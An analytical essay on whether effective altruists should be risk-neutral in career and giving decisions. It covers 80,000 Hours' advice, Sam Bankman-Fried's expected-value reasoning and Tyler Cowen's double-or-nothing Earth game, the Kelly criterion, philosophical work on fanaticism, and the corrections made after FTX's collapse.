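# Risk neutrality in careers aimed at doing good, before and after FTX

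## The case for taking more risk to do good, 2012 to 2022

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members put that question to their jobs as well as to their donations. In 2012, by 80,000 Hours' own account, Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. (The name is roughly the number of hours in a working life.)

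One path 80,000 Hours recommended was earning to give, which meant taking a high-paying job in order to donate much of the income. Finance was the obvious place to do it. In *Alex Gordon-Brown on making millions for charity each year* (2017), the organisation said that people aged 25 to 30 with outstanding mathematical skill could earn millions a year in quantitative trading, and that it knew several traders who donated more than a million dollars a year.

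Sam Bankman-Fried became the best-known person to follow this path. Hoffower (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist*, described his aim as getting rich to give the money away well. He earned a physics degree at MIT and began his career at the trading firm Jane Street. He then founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies, and in 2019 FTX, an exchange where customers traded them, according to the Economic Club of New York (2022). By early 2022 he was worth tens of billions of dollars and planned to give away almost all of it. FTX went bankrupt that November, after propping up Alameda with FTX customers' money.

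By 2022, people in and around 80,000 Hours had been arguing for ten years that anyone who wants to do good should take more risk than they would for their own benefit.

### Money and impact

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of $10,000 has an expected value of $1,000. Someone who is risk-neutral about money is indifferent between that chance and a certain $1,000, and between any other gamble and a sure sum equal to its expected value. Hardly anyone is risk-neutral about their own money, because it has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

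Risk neutrality about impact is indifference between a sure amount of good and a gamble with the same average amount of good. It differs from risk neutrality about money when returns diminish, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, which would save 100,000 lives. Another $10 billion would save only 60,000, because the best opportunities would be gone. The donor is offered a fair coin flip that would leave them with either $20 billion or nothing. On average, the gamble leaves the donor with $10 billion, the same as they already have. But it saves an average of 80,000 lives, half of 160,000, compared with 100,000 for keeping the money, so a donor who is risk-neutral about impact would turn it down.

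A common way to model this is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of money adds the same amount of good. A coin flip that either doubles a $10 billion fortune or halves it has an average result of $12.5 billion, so anyone risk-neutral about money should take it. Under logarithmic returns, the flip is equally likely to gain or lose one doubling, so a donor who is risk-neutral about impact should be indifferent. Neutrality about impact implies neutrality about money only if the good rises in proportion to the money across the whole range of the gamble. Most of what follows depends on whether that condition holds, and for whom.

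Neutrality about impact can be disputed. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended risk aversion as rational even without diminishing returns. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Risk aversion* mentions her view as a possible exception, but otherwise concludes that altruists may do best to be approximately risk-neutral overall. It lists a preference for risky careers among the "interesting and surprising" consequences, citing a 2012 article by the researcher Carl Shulman.

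### Shulman's founders

Shulman's article, 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?*, concerns an invented Google engineer on $120,000 a year who is tempted to start his own company. To find out what such a person can expect, Shulman turned to the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who had followed thousands of American startups from their first venture capital to sale, flotation or failure. Grouped into four bands, their figures for the value of the founders' shares look like this:

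| Founders' shares at exit (2006 dollars) | Share of companies | Share of all founders' gains |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 67.4% | 0.7% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| Over $100 million | 1.9% | 50.9% |

Two thirds of founding teams ended up with less than a million dollars, many of them with nothing. But the mean was $9.2 million per team, because fewer than one company in fifty produced half of all the gains. The median time to exit was 49 months, so Shulman put the mean at over $2.25 million a year per team. The paper had no data on how many founders shared that income. A note added in November 2015 gives a later figure of $5.8 million per founder, salary included, or about $1.4 million a year, which is still more than ten times the engineer's pay.

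On purely selfish grounds, perhaps he should not quit. Hall and Woodward also calculated the guaranteed sum a founder should accept in place of a randomly chosen team's payoff, given different degrees of risk aversion. With a risk-aversion coefficient of zero, meaning risk neutrality about money, the sum is the full $9.2 million. It falls to $2.0 million at a coefficient of one, which corresponds to logarithmic returns, $0.9 million at two and $0.6 million at three.

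A small example helps explain the size of the cut. Someone with $100,000 in savings has a 10% chance of gaining $10 million and a 90% chance of gaining nothing. The average gain is $1 million. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to this person, the gamble is worth as much as a certain gain of about $59,000. Winning would double the savings more than six times, to $10.1 million, but a 10% chance of that averages only about two thirds of one doubling. Nearly all of the average gain comes from money the person would receive when already rich, when each extra dollar is worth little to them.

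Shulman wrote that the cut is over 90% with standard estimates of risk aversion. Accounting for the many startups that never get venture funding lowered his estimate of the founder's prospects to near the Google salary.

Shulman then considered what happens if the engineer gives the money to charity. A tenth pair of shoes does the engineer little good, but a tenth vaccine protects a child as well as the first did. As a donor, he "can often" treat a $1,000 donation as worth the same as a one-in-ten chance of donating $10,000. The 90% cut reflected only personal consumption, so it does not apply to the money he donates. Shulman suggested that instead of giving $10,000 from his salary, the engineer could promise, say, half of any proceeds above $10 million. His own standard of living would stay about as secure as before, while the charity would bear the risk.

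By the table's figures, that promise would mean giving nothing in 87% of cases, but still giving about $3.6 million per team on average. The argument is strong and seems to me hard to fault for the person it describes.

Shulman wrote that the argument holds as long as the engineer's donations do not become huge relative to the cause, because a very large donor uses up the best opportunities. This hardly matters for someone giving a few million dollars to global health. But the expected value comes from the rare enormous successes, and in those cases a donor is most likely to be large relative to the cause. Assuming constant returns therefore becomes less safe as a career plan relies on more extreme success.

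Christiano (2013) took up the same problem for investments within a year or so, in *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)*. Tomasik also wrote about it, heading one passage "Why risk neutrality is never completely true". The career advice mostly came without such qualifications. Some time after April 2019, in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, most of the contributors, all people whose work the organisation admired, said talented young people were too cautious. One praised effective altruists for telling people to be risk-neutral, "especially with their charity money". The dissent was mainly about who can afford to take risks. One contributor pointed out that high-risk careers are frightening for working-class people with nothing to fall back on, and others recommended savings or a backup plan.

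### "Limit downsides, target upsides"

Todd turned the argument into general advice in 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Ambition* dates to 12 November 2021. The following April, 80,000 Hours' *Starter Guide* (2022) listed it among the key articles on career strategy. 80,000 Hours has since revised *Be more ambitious*, and the version described below predates FTX's collapse.

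Todd first warned about overconfidence. More than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, but about 2% did. He then gave four reasons why people who want to do good should aim high anyway.

His main reason, like Shulman's, was that helping two people is twice as good as helping one. A 10% chance of saving 200 lives (20 in expectation) therefore beats a 90% chance of saving 10 (9 in expectation). He added that in fields such as research and entrepreneurship, a few people account for much of the total impact, so most of the expected value of entering the field comes from the best scenario. A person who aims high also learns whether an amazing path is open to them, and if they fail, they can usually switch without losing much. Finally, he thought long shots were neglected. An official who funds five failures in a row will probably lose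 their job, however good the bets were, while a success earns at most some praise and a modest raise. Fewer people therefore compete at the top, and a charity with a $100 million budget may not be ten times harder to found than one with $10 million.

The example with lives is about impact, and anyone who is risk-neutral about impact should accept it. Todd also gave an example about money. He wrote that most people would rather have $10 million for certain than a 2% chance of $10 billion, but that the gamble is about 20 times better for someone who will donate the money. That is correct only if the ten-billionth dollar does as much good as the first. Todd had left out Shulman's condition, even though the scale was a thousand times larger than the one at which Shulman's founders became rich.

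The slogan was "limit downsides, target upsides", and Todd put the downsides first. He advised readers to drop or modify any option that might do serious harm to themselves or to the world, and only then to choose among the rest by their best outcomes. Bill Gates, he noted, had kept open the option of going back to Harvard. Todd mostly advised avoiding projects that might make the world worse. But nearly all his practical steps concerned the reader's own life: savings, health, a backup plan, and a reputation intact enough to try again. He offered little help in applying his general warning about harm to plans that put other people's money at risk.

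Bankman-Fried was the most prominent example. Todd wrote that several thousand people had changed careers on 80,000 Hours' advice, and that one of them was already a billionaire who had pledged his wealth to solving global problems. Todd credited Bankman-Fried's talent and privileged background, but also said he had taken the idea of becoming a billionaire more seriously than almost any other reader. His success is weak evidence about what happens to people who aim that high because, as in the basketball example, he was picked out of several thousand for having succeeded.

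### Bankman-Fried's advice

Bankman-Fried gave a stronger version of the same advice. Speaking to effective altruism students at Stanford, he told those considering earning to give to ask which path had the highest expected earnings. If they thought a plan had more than a 30% chance of reaching its target, he said, "you're almost certainly not being ambitious enough". He said the median donation on a well-chosen path would very likely be zero or close to it, though success should still be plausible. He saw no special virtue in having at least some impact, since the good adds up across everyone who tries.

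Hall and Woodward's data on founders support Bankman-Fried's claim about the median. His 30% rule, however, rests on a guess that the best available bets are nearly always long shots. Expected value alone gives no reason to distrust a plan because it will probably work. The rule also relies on people's own estimates of their chances, without correcting for overconfidence. If students overestimate their chances even a fraction as badly as the basketball players did, a plan they give a 30% chance is already a very long shot. Elsewhere in the talk, Bankman-Fried recommended following a calculation that "seems like it can't possibly be right but kind of feels cool", arguing that it is probably right in expectation.

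Bankman-Fried explained his thinking at greatest length in an interview with Rob Wiblin, head of research at 80,000 Hours. It was recorded in February 2022 (80,000 Hours, 2022) and published on 14 April as *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). Bankman-Fried said he had come to earning to give through MacAskill and Todd while he was at MIT. He asked The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, whether it would rather employ him or receive his donations, and was told "Definitely your donations."

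Alameda began as an experiment. In late 2017, a few billion dollars' worth of bitcoin changed hands each day, at prices that differed by a few percent between exchanges. If Sam Bankman-Fried could capture 5% of the volume, or roughly $100 million a day, and earn 1% on it, he would make $1 million a day. The data looked as if they might be fake, but a month of trading would show whether they were. Todd's point about information is most persuasive in cases like this, where there is little to lose and the answer comes quickly.

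FTX was a bigger bet, because Alameda was already doing well. Bankman-Fried thought there was at least an 80% chance of building a better exchange than the existing ones, but he had no idea how to attract customers. He put the chance of any success at 20%, and nobody else at the company was as optimistic. The leading exchanges made a few billion dollars a year, so a 20% chance of matching them was worth perhaps $400 million a year. He lowered that to about $100 million a year, or perhaps a billion dollars of value, because a successful FTX might not become the biggest exchange. "These are big numbers, right?" he told 80,000 Hours. The calculation treats failure as worth zero and leaves out the possibility that customers would lose their deposits.

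Bankman-Fried could justify such bets only if Shulman's condition held for a billionaire, and he argued that it did. He said that more good is always more good. He granted that money might in principle stop mattering, but the world has eight billion people, governments spend tens of trillions of dollars a year, and fighting a single tropical disease can absorb a billion dollars a year. He concluded that donors could give at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good things to fund.

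Wiblin agreed. He said our instincts about risk come from ordinary life, where even a millionaire's life gets only so much better and losing everything is very bad. Doing good has no such declining returns, "or not really", at the scale of what one person can earn, "so you kind of want to just be risk neutral." For an individual to stake $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing "would be madness", he said, but "from an altruistic point of view, it's not so crazy". He allowed that this was perhaps only an even bet, but thought altruists should be "much more open to making radical gambles like that". Bankman-Fried completely agreed. The episode's description repeated the idea with a choice between $1 billion and a chance of $15 billion. A month before the recording, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried had extended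 the idea to a coin flip with the Earth as the stake.

The $10 billion gamble requires constant returns, which the $100 billion figure does not establish. A donor could spend $100 billion before running out of good projects and still do less good with the last billion than with the first. The estimate was also rough. Later in the interview, Bankman-Fried listed about $10 billion of identifiable projects against pandemics and suggested another $10 billion for politics, adding that he was making that number up. Artificial intelligence might need tens of billions more, or rather little. He placed himself at one end of the range of opinion on how much money the field could use.

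Wiblin himself gave a reason for doubt in the same conversation. Money committed to effective altruist causes had reached an estimated $46 billion and was growing faster than anyone could spend it well. He feared that returns would diminish and that the marginal project in ten years would be "noticeably more mediocre". MacAskill illustrated the problem with figures in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, posted on 10 May 2022. GiveWell, which recommends charities, was funding work at least eight times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people. Even if it lowered the bar to five times, it would still have more money than it could place. At the lower bar, the last dollar would do five eighths as much good as before.

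Bankman-Fried and Wiblin had a stronger case for taking risks with impact than with money. Bankman-Fried thought that the best strategy for doing good would probably fail, perhaps with a more than even chance of no impact at all, and that effective altruists should almost celebrate people who try such strategies and fail. Wiblin described someone who had thought the goal was to maximise the chance of a reasonably large impact. He said the goal is to maximise expected impact, which may mean accepting a very high chance of achieving nothing. If a thousand people each take an independent one-in-ten chance, about a hundred will succeed, and the people they help have no reason to mind that the rest failed.

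In these examples, failure means achieving nothing. Wiblin also mentioned someone who was stuck because every plan on their list seemed to have a 20% chance of doing harm. He said that was the best one could expect in such an uncertain field, provided there was no high chance of catastrophe and the good outweighed the bad. Bankman-Fried suggested that people who hesitate in this way write down whether the expected value is positive, and go ahead if it is. This claim differs from risk neutrality about money or impact because the people who bear the risk may not be those who chose it, and they might not agree to it even if the expected value is positive.

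Both men were talking about projects, but the question also applied to Bankman-Fried's companies. Wiblin recalled that in the early days Bankman-Fried had often accepted some risk of going bust for a chance of making many times more money. Bankman-Fried agreed. He said the policy had been to maximise expected value, and that they would have had a significant chance of going bust if they had not done everything exactly right. He put the chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion at under 10%. FTX failed seven months after the interview came out.

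MacAskill thought effective altruists were on the whole too cautious, but in his May post he also warned about harm. He called for "judicious ambition" and wrote that for a project meant to do good, "the amount of harm that you can do is basically unbounded", whereas in business the worst that can generally happen is bankruptcy. Todd had made the same comparison in 2021, saying that losses in startups and investing are normally limited to the original investment. That is true of a founder's own stake, but FTX also held its customers' money, which they could not withdraw when it failed.

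## Bankman-Fried's coin flip and the problem of fanaticism

In Wiblin's example, a donor staked $10 billion on a coin flip. The economist Tyler Cowen had already asked Bankman-Fried about a much larger stake. Cowen recorded their conversation for his podcast on 6 January 2022 and released it in March.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

Cowen first asked Bankman-Fried whether he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, meaning someone who agrees with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness, and Bankman-Fried said yes. Cowen then asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried said. This position applies risk neutrality about impact to the whole world.

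Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. In the transcript published by Conversations with Tyler, Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths were in universes that could not interact. Otherwise, people might have settled the second planet eventually anyway, and a copy would not double the value. He also wondered how anyone could know the offer was real, but agreed to set that aside.

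Cowen asked what chance there was of having anything left, adding, "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" Bankman-Fried replied, "Well, not necessarily. Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." He never said outright that he would play, but he gave no reason to refuse or to stop. People later disputed how seriously he meant this answer, which came up at his sentencing.

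Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, which is 0.51 times two, and multiplies the chance of survival by 0.51.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10^30 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.2 |

A player who goes ten rounds has about a 1 in 840 chance of ending with 1,024 Earths, and otherwise ends with nothing. Bankman-Fried was right that ruin is not certain after any fixed number of rounds. But one more round always raises the expected value by 2%, so someone who maximises expected value will keep playing, and a player who never stops loses everything with probability one.

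In the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli posed in 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if tails comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the total is infinite. Yet someone who paid $1,000 to play would come out ahead only about once in 512 games, and hardly anyone would pay that much.

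The player in Bernoulli's game can lose only the entry fee, and tails ends the game with a prize, whereas tails in Cowen's game destroys both the winnings and everything that existed at the start. The expected value of Cowen's game is also finite after any fixed number of rounds. The problem is that a series of bets, each favourable on average, leads to almost certain ruin.

### The Kelly criterion

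The standard strategy for gamblers and investors facing repeated favourable bets is to stake only part of their money each time. The Kelly criterion, published in 1956 by John Kelly of Bell Labs, gives the share that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a player stakes a fraction f of their wealth on each flip of Cowen's coin, for money. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds about 51% of flips are wins, so wealth is multiplied by a typical factor of (1 + f)^0.51 × (1 − f)^0.49 per round. This factor is largest when f is 2% and falls to zero when f is 100%.

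The edge is so small that a Kelly bettor would typically be only about 2% richer after 100 rounds, and would need nearly 10,000 rounds to grow sevenfold. Someone who stakes everything each round gets a sevenfold increase after 100 rounds on average, but will almost certainly lose everything. Cowen's game does not let anyone stake just 2% of the Earth, so a Kelly bettor would refuse to play.

Bankman-Fried had rejected Kelly's rule for himself in a 2020 Twitter thread, which *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, by Constantin, quotes at length. He imagined having $100,000 and being offered a one-time bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times his stake. Under Kelly's rule, he would bet about $10,000. He said he would bet more like $50,000, because his utility function was not really logarithmic but "closer to linear." His reason, which he later repeated to Wiblin, was that the world's problems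 are vast compared with any one person's money. But someone with exactly linear utility would have bet the full $100,000.

On Cowen's coin, betting five times the Kelly amount would mean staking 10% of one's money each round, which sounds less extreme than betting everything. After 1,000 rounds, the average fortune would be about seven times its starting size, but the typical player would have lost about 95% of their money.

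Constantin objected that Bankman-Fried had treated Kelly's rule as a matter of taste, suited to people whose returns happen to be logarithmic. The rule doesn't need that assumption, because the logarithm comes from turning the product of repeated bets into a sum. Over a long enough run, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who bets any other fixed fraction of their money.

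She is right about that, but her conclusion that Bankman-Fried was wrong by his own standards does not follow. Staking everything each round maximises expected wealth after any fixed number of rounds, and Kelly's rule does not. Constantin put this down to winning streaks of probability zero, but a commenter pointed out that events of probability zero add nothing to an expected value. After any finite number of rounds, an unbroken streak still has a small positive probability, and its payoff is large enough to dominate the expected value. Someone who cares only about expected wealth can therefore accept Kelly's mathematics and still bet everything.

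### Fanaticism

In Cowen's game, nearly all the expected value comes from very unlikely outcomes. Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than any guaranteed good. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must accept this view. Many people take that as proof that something is wrong with maximising expected value, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) showed that fanaticism is hard to avoid.

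"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is worth ten years but works with probability 0.999. Each later swap again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

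One response is to accept every trade, which is fanaticism, though Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness. Another is to refuse at some point, however much the devil offers for a tiny extra risk. They call this timidity. A third is to say that every ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas found all three hard to accept.

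Ordinary diminishing returns do not solve the problem. Suppose someone values a lifespan by its number of digits, so that 10 years is worth two units, 100 years three, and dying tonight nothing. This person stops after about 1,000 trades, with a 37% chance of collecting. But if the devil instead multiplies the number of digits by ten with each trade, the person will accept every trade. Someone who maximises expected value can avoid this only if value has an upper limit.

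Such a limit on value has odd consequences. Suppose 10 billion happy years is already very close to it. One coin flip offers either 10 billion happy years or an hour of misery, and a second offers either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. The second flip can be worse, because the extra happy years add almost nothing near the limit and may not outweigh the extra second of misery. The value of helping people now could also depend on how much good had already happened in distant galaxies, because that would determine how close the universe was to the limit.

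Constantin suggested treating sufficiently improbable events as impossible. Beckstead and Thomas pointed out that almost any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail. Their better version ignores only the very best and worst outcomes, but it still gives strange results at the cut-off. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the cut-off would be no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it.

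Fanaticism has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas used it to construct a version of the St Petersburg game that is better than each of its possible prizes. A player who had won any prize, however large, would hand it back for another turn. A fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to a guaranteed finite good of any size. Bankman-Fried had told Cowen that expected value works well with finite numbers but becomes confusing with infinity, which nobody had a good account of. That was too optimistic, because this St Petersburg game makes trouble for expected value even though all its prizes are finite.

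Wilkinson (2020) argued in *In defense of fanaticism* that we should accept it anyway. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 to save one life for certain or fund research with perhaps a one in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He thinks the research is better. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but distrusts the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

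In his strongest argument, Wilkinson showed that if fanaticism is false, a person's choice between a safe option and a long shot can depend on their uncertainty about things nobody can now change, such as how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. They may have to judge the long shot better than the safe option while knowing that further research, whatever it uncovered, would lead them to judge it no better. Tarsney (2024) similarly argued in *Against anti‐fanaticism* that we cannot fully satisfy our intuitions against fanaticism without giving up at least one of three very plausible principles.

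Some effective altruists have defended Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen by arguing that people misjudge the prize when they rely on intuition. Twice as many people, or a second planet, might not be worth twice as much as the world and its entire future. A prize worth that much might have to include an end to ageing and nearly all suffering, and after a few wins there might be nothing left worth the risk. It is fair to say that doubling the value of everything is hard to imagine, but Bankman-Fried was defending a bet on a second Earth. And a player who stops because the world is already nearly perfect has accepted an upper limit on value, with the consequences that Beckstead and Thomas described.

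The game also risks the lives of eight billion people without their consent. Even if 60% of them voted to play, the rest would face the risk of death against their will, and risk neutrality about impact cannot by itself justify that.

### Risk aversion about the good itself

Even if Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism succeed, they do not show that Bankman-Fried should play. Fanaticism is the view that some prize would be large enough to justify a risk. As Buchak's theory makes clear, this differs from the claim that a doubling is large enough to justify a 49% chance of losing everything.

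In standard decision theory, a rational person weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak thinks people may also decide how much the better outcomes should count. Her example in Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, is a choice between a stable job worth 4 units to the person and a start-up with these prospects:

| How the start-up turns out | Probability | Value to the person |
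|---|---|---|
| Fails | 20% | 1 |
| Moderate success | 50% | 4 |
| Very successful | 29% | 6 |
| Amazingly successful | 1% | 7 |

The start-up's expected value is 4.01, just enough to beat the job. Buchak's method starts from the worst outcome, 1 unit, and adds each possible improvement: 3 more units with probability 80%, another 2 with probability 30%, and a final 1 with probability 1%. A cautious person might square those probabilities, which shrinks the less likely improvements the most. The start-up is then worth 3.10, less than the job. A venturesome person who took square roots would value it at 4.88. Buchak considers both of them rational, along with someone who goes by expected value. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Buchak (2016) described the choice as one between prudence and venturesomeness, which each person must make for themselves.

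A person who squares probabilities would value one round of Cowen's game at about half an Earth (0.51 squared times two) and would refuse to play. If each win multiplied the number of Earths by four, the same person would play and keep playing. Buchak's theory can therefore justify refusing Bankman-Fried's bet, but not a bet with a large enough prize. Beckstead and Thomas made the general point that the theory does not avoid fanaticism unless value has an upper limit.

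Critics disagree about whether this sort of caution is rational, especially for altruists. Effective Altruism Concepts notes that others can exploit people who are risk-averse about value itself. Buchak replies that none of these arguments shows her cautious person to be irrational. In a paper on whether cautious donors should spread their money over several charities, Snowden (2015) argued that such caution is unjustified when a person's preferences are altruistic. According to *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024), standard theory is too strict, but Buchak's is also flawed because it can make someone care whether a coin toss decides between two options they consider equally good.

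### Ordinary careers

Fanaticism matters little to most career choices. Todd's example compared a 10% chance of saving 200 lives with a 90% chance of saving 10. No sensible rule for ignoring tiny probabilities would apply to a 10% chance, and saving 200 lives would hardly bring the world closer to any upper limit on value. Fanaticism does matter for someone who chooses a job because it has, say, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction.

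Constantin thought Bankman-Fried had confused ordinary ambition with risk-neutral altruism, a much stranger motive. Even at the 20% odds he gave FTX, she considered it an obvious bet for almost anyone with enough savings to survive a year without income, including people who were neither altruistic nor risk-neutral.

Buchak's theory makes more difference to Todd's example. Squaring the probabilities gives the long shot a value of 2 lives and the safer option 8.1, which reverses Todd's conclusion. But if a thousand people face the same choice, with independent results, and all take the long shot, they will save about 20,000 lives on average, and the total will rarely be far from that. Applying the same cautious weighting to the combined total gives about 18,900 lives for the long shots and 8,900 for the safer careers. So even a cautious person should want the group to take the risk, if they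 care about how many people it helps.

Some people also care about what their own actions achieve. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst states of the world from wanting to avoid achieving nothing or doing harm oneself. Someone with the second concern might reasonably choose the safer career whatever the other 999 do.

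The argument from large numbers depends on the bets being small and independent. A donor who provides less than a thousandth of a cause's money can stake their whole contribution on a good bet and still risk a smaller share of the cause's money than the Kelly criterion's 2%. That protection disappears if most of the cause's donors take the same bet, or if one billionaire provides much of its funding, and diminishing returns make the loss worse.

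As Todd pointed out, people whose long shot fails can usually switch to something else. But someone who bets all the gains from each success on the next gamble is playing Cowen's game with money. Five double-or-nothing bets in a row, each with a 60% chance of winning, would on average multiply a fortune by about two and a half, but there is a 92% chance of ending up with nothing.

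## What was withdrawn and what was kept after FTX collapsed, 2022 to 2023

Alameda lost heavily on its trades, and FTX covered the losses with customers' deposits. Much of what Alameda still owned on paper was FTT, a token that FTX had issued. When that became public in November 2022, the rival exchange Binance sold its FTT, the price collapsed, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, billions of dollars of which were missing. Bankman-Fried's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Kaufman (2022), in *If Professional Investors Missed This*, called the fund one of the largest funders in effective altruism.

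Risk neutrality is a view about which gambles are worth taking, and it gives nobody the right to gamble with other people's money. Someone who loses their own money on a fair bet may be foolish but has wronged nobody by losing it. FTX's customers had deposited money to trade, and had not agreed to lend it to Alameda. If Alameda's trades had paid off, the customers would have got back only what was already theirs, while Bankman-Fried and his causes would have kept the profit. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that clear-thinking effective altruists should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds, he must have thought himself above such considerations.

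The advice about risk would have needed correcting even if FTX had been honest. The clearest mistake was in the text that introduced Bankman-Fried's interview on the 80,000 Hours website, and critics had found it within two weeks of the bankruptcy.

### A certain billion or a chance of fifteen

Wiblin had written that text in April 2022. It began by saying that it made sense to play safe when choosing between $1 million for yourself for certain and a 10% chance of $15 million. But anyone choosing between donating $1 billion for certain and a 10% chance of donating $15 billion should "swing for the fences". Wiblin called this Bankman-Fried's "totally rational but rarely seen" approach.

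The description defined expected value as the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good it would be, which is risk neutrality about impact. One reader later defended the description on those grounds. But the gamble is better only if $15 billion does more than ten times as much good as $1 billion, and the description gave no reason to think it does.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias had heard a similar argument from Bankman-Fried months earlier and had taken it for bluster. Yglesias (2022), *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, accepted the reasoning for small donors to global health. If a hundred people each had to choose between a guaranteed $1 million and a 10% chance of $15 million, he would want all of them to gamble, because together they would give $150 million on average instead of $100 million. If the gambles are independent, the group also has about an 88% chance of giving more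 than $100 million.

Yglesias rejected the argument for risk neutrality when it was applied to billions of dollars spent on grants, political advocacy and building a movement, where returns clearly diminish. To show that fraud was not the only problem, he imagined a "Probability Fairy" offering Bankman-Fried a bet with a very slightly better than even chance of doubling all his money, and otherwise losing it all. A loss would force everything Bankman-Fried funded to shut down without warning, and Yglesias thought this harm would far outweigh the benefit of doubling the money. He was troubled that others had repeated Bankman-Fried's view as "sound EA doctrine".

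Wiblin replied on 25 November in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (Wiblin, 2022). He entirely agreed with Yglesias that returns to money diminish at large scales, and faster in niche causes. He described "totally rational" as somewhere between an oversimplification and an error, and said that risk neutrality about dollars would be "severely misguided". A foundation with $15 billion would more than double the resources of the causes Bankman-Fried cared about most, and perhaps multiply them by as much as five, so Wiblin leaned towards a certain $1 billion over a 10% chance of $15 billion. He would still take a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, because $15 million spread over several years would add less than 1% to the fields he was likely to fund.

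A simple model illustrates why the scale matters so much, though it doesn't estimate real returns. Suppose returns in a field are logarithmic and other donors have already given it B billion dollars. Adding $1 billion is then worth ln((B+1)/B), and a 10% chance of adding $15 billion is worth 0.1 × ln((B+15)/B).

| Other money in the field | Certain $1 billion | 10% chance of $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
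| $5 billion | 0.182 | 0.139 |
| $11.5 billion | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| $20 billion | 0.049 | 0.056 |

The certain $1 billion is better than the gamble on $15 billion in the small field, but not in the large one. The gamble becomes better once the field has about $11.5 billion. At that size, winning would multiply the field's money by about 2.3, which is within Wiblin's range of two to five. If the sums are $1 million and $15 million instead, the gamble is worth about 50% more than the certain sum even in the $5 billion field, almost the same advantage as with constant returns.

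Some commenters thought Wiblin had now conceded too much. Misha Yagudin argued that altruists probably should take the 10% chance of $15 billion. He wrote that refusing it implied the extra money would cut the value of a further dollar to roughly a third, and he doubted such a steep drop. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had not drastically changed its standard for global health grants when its funds changed. He also complained that Wiblin had hardly mentioned the movement's total funds, which Yagudin put at about $60 billion before the crash and $20 billion after it.

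Yagudin's threshold is about right if the value of each further dollar falls linearly. If returns are logarithmic, the threshold is easier to meet, and refusing makes sense once the last dollar does less than about 43% as much good as the first. Wiblin had guessed "less than half", which is too close to both thresholds to show whether refusing made sense. He told Yagudin that there was a plausible case for both choices.

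Others asked whether Wiblin had held these views all along. A commenter called "pseudonym" found it hard to see how he could have published advice he considered severely misguided for the sake of simplicity. Another quoted the interview in which Wiblin himself had endorsed risk neutrality. Wiblin answered that he had held the more cautious view for as long as he could remember. He said he had been introducing expected value to listeners who might never have heard of it, more than 99.9% of whom would never deal with billions. He added that colleagues rarely checked the substance of episode descriptions, and called the passage from the interview "pretty cringe".

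His account is believable because he had worried in the same interview about diminishing returns to the whole movement's money. As Wiblin pointed out, 80,000 Hours' own framework for comparing problems also implies logarithmic returns if its measure of tractability is held fixed. But listeners could not have learned from the description that he disagreed with the gamble.

### Losing together

Wiblin also regretted not mentioning correlated risk. The hundred donors in Yglesias's example do well because their gambles are independent. If the same event decided all hundred gambles, there would be a 90% chance that nobody gave anything.

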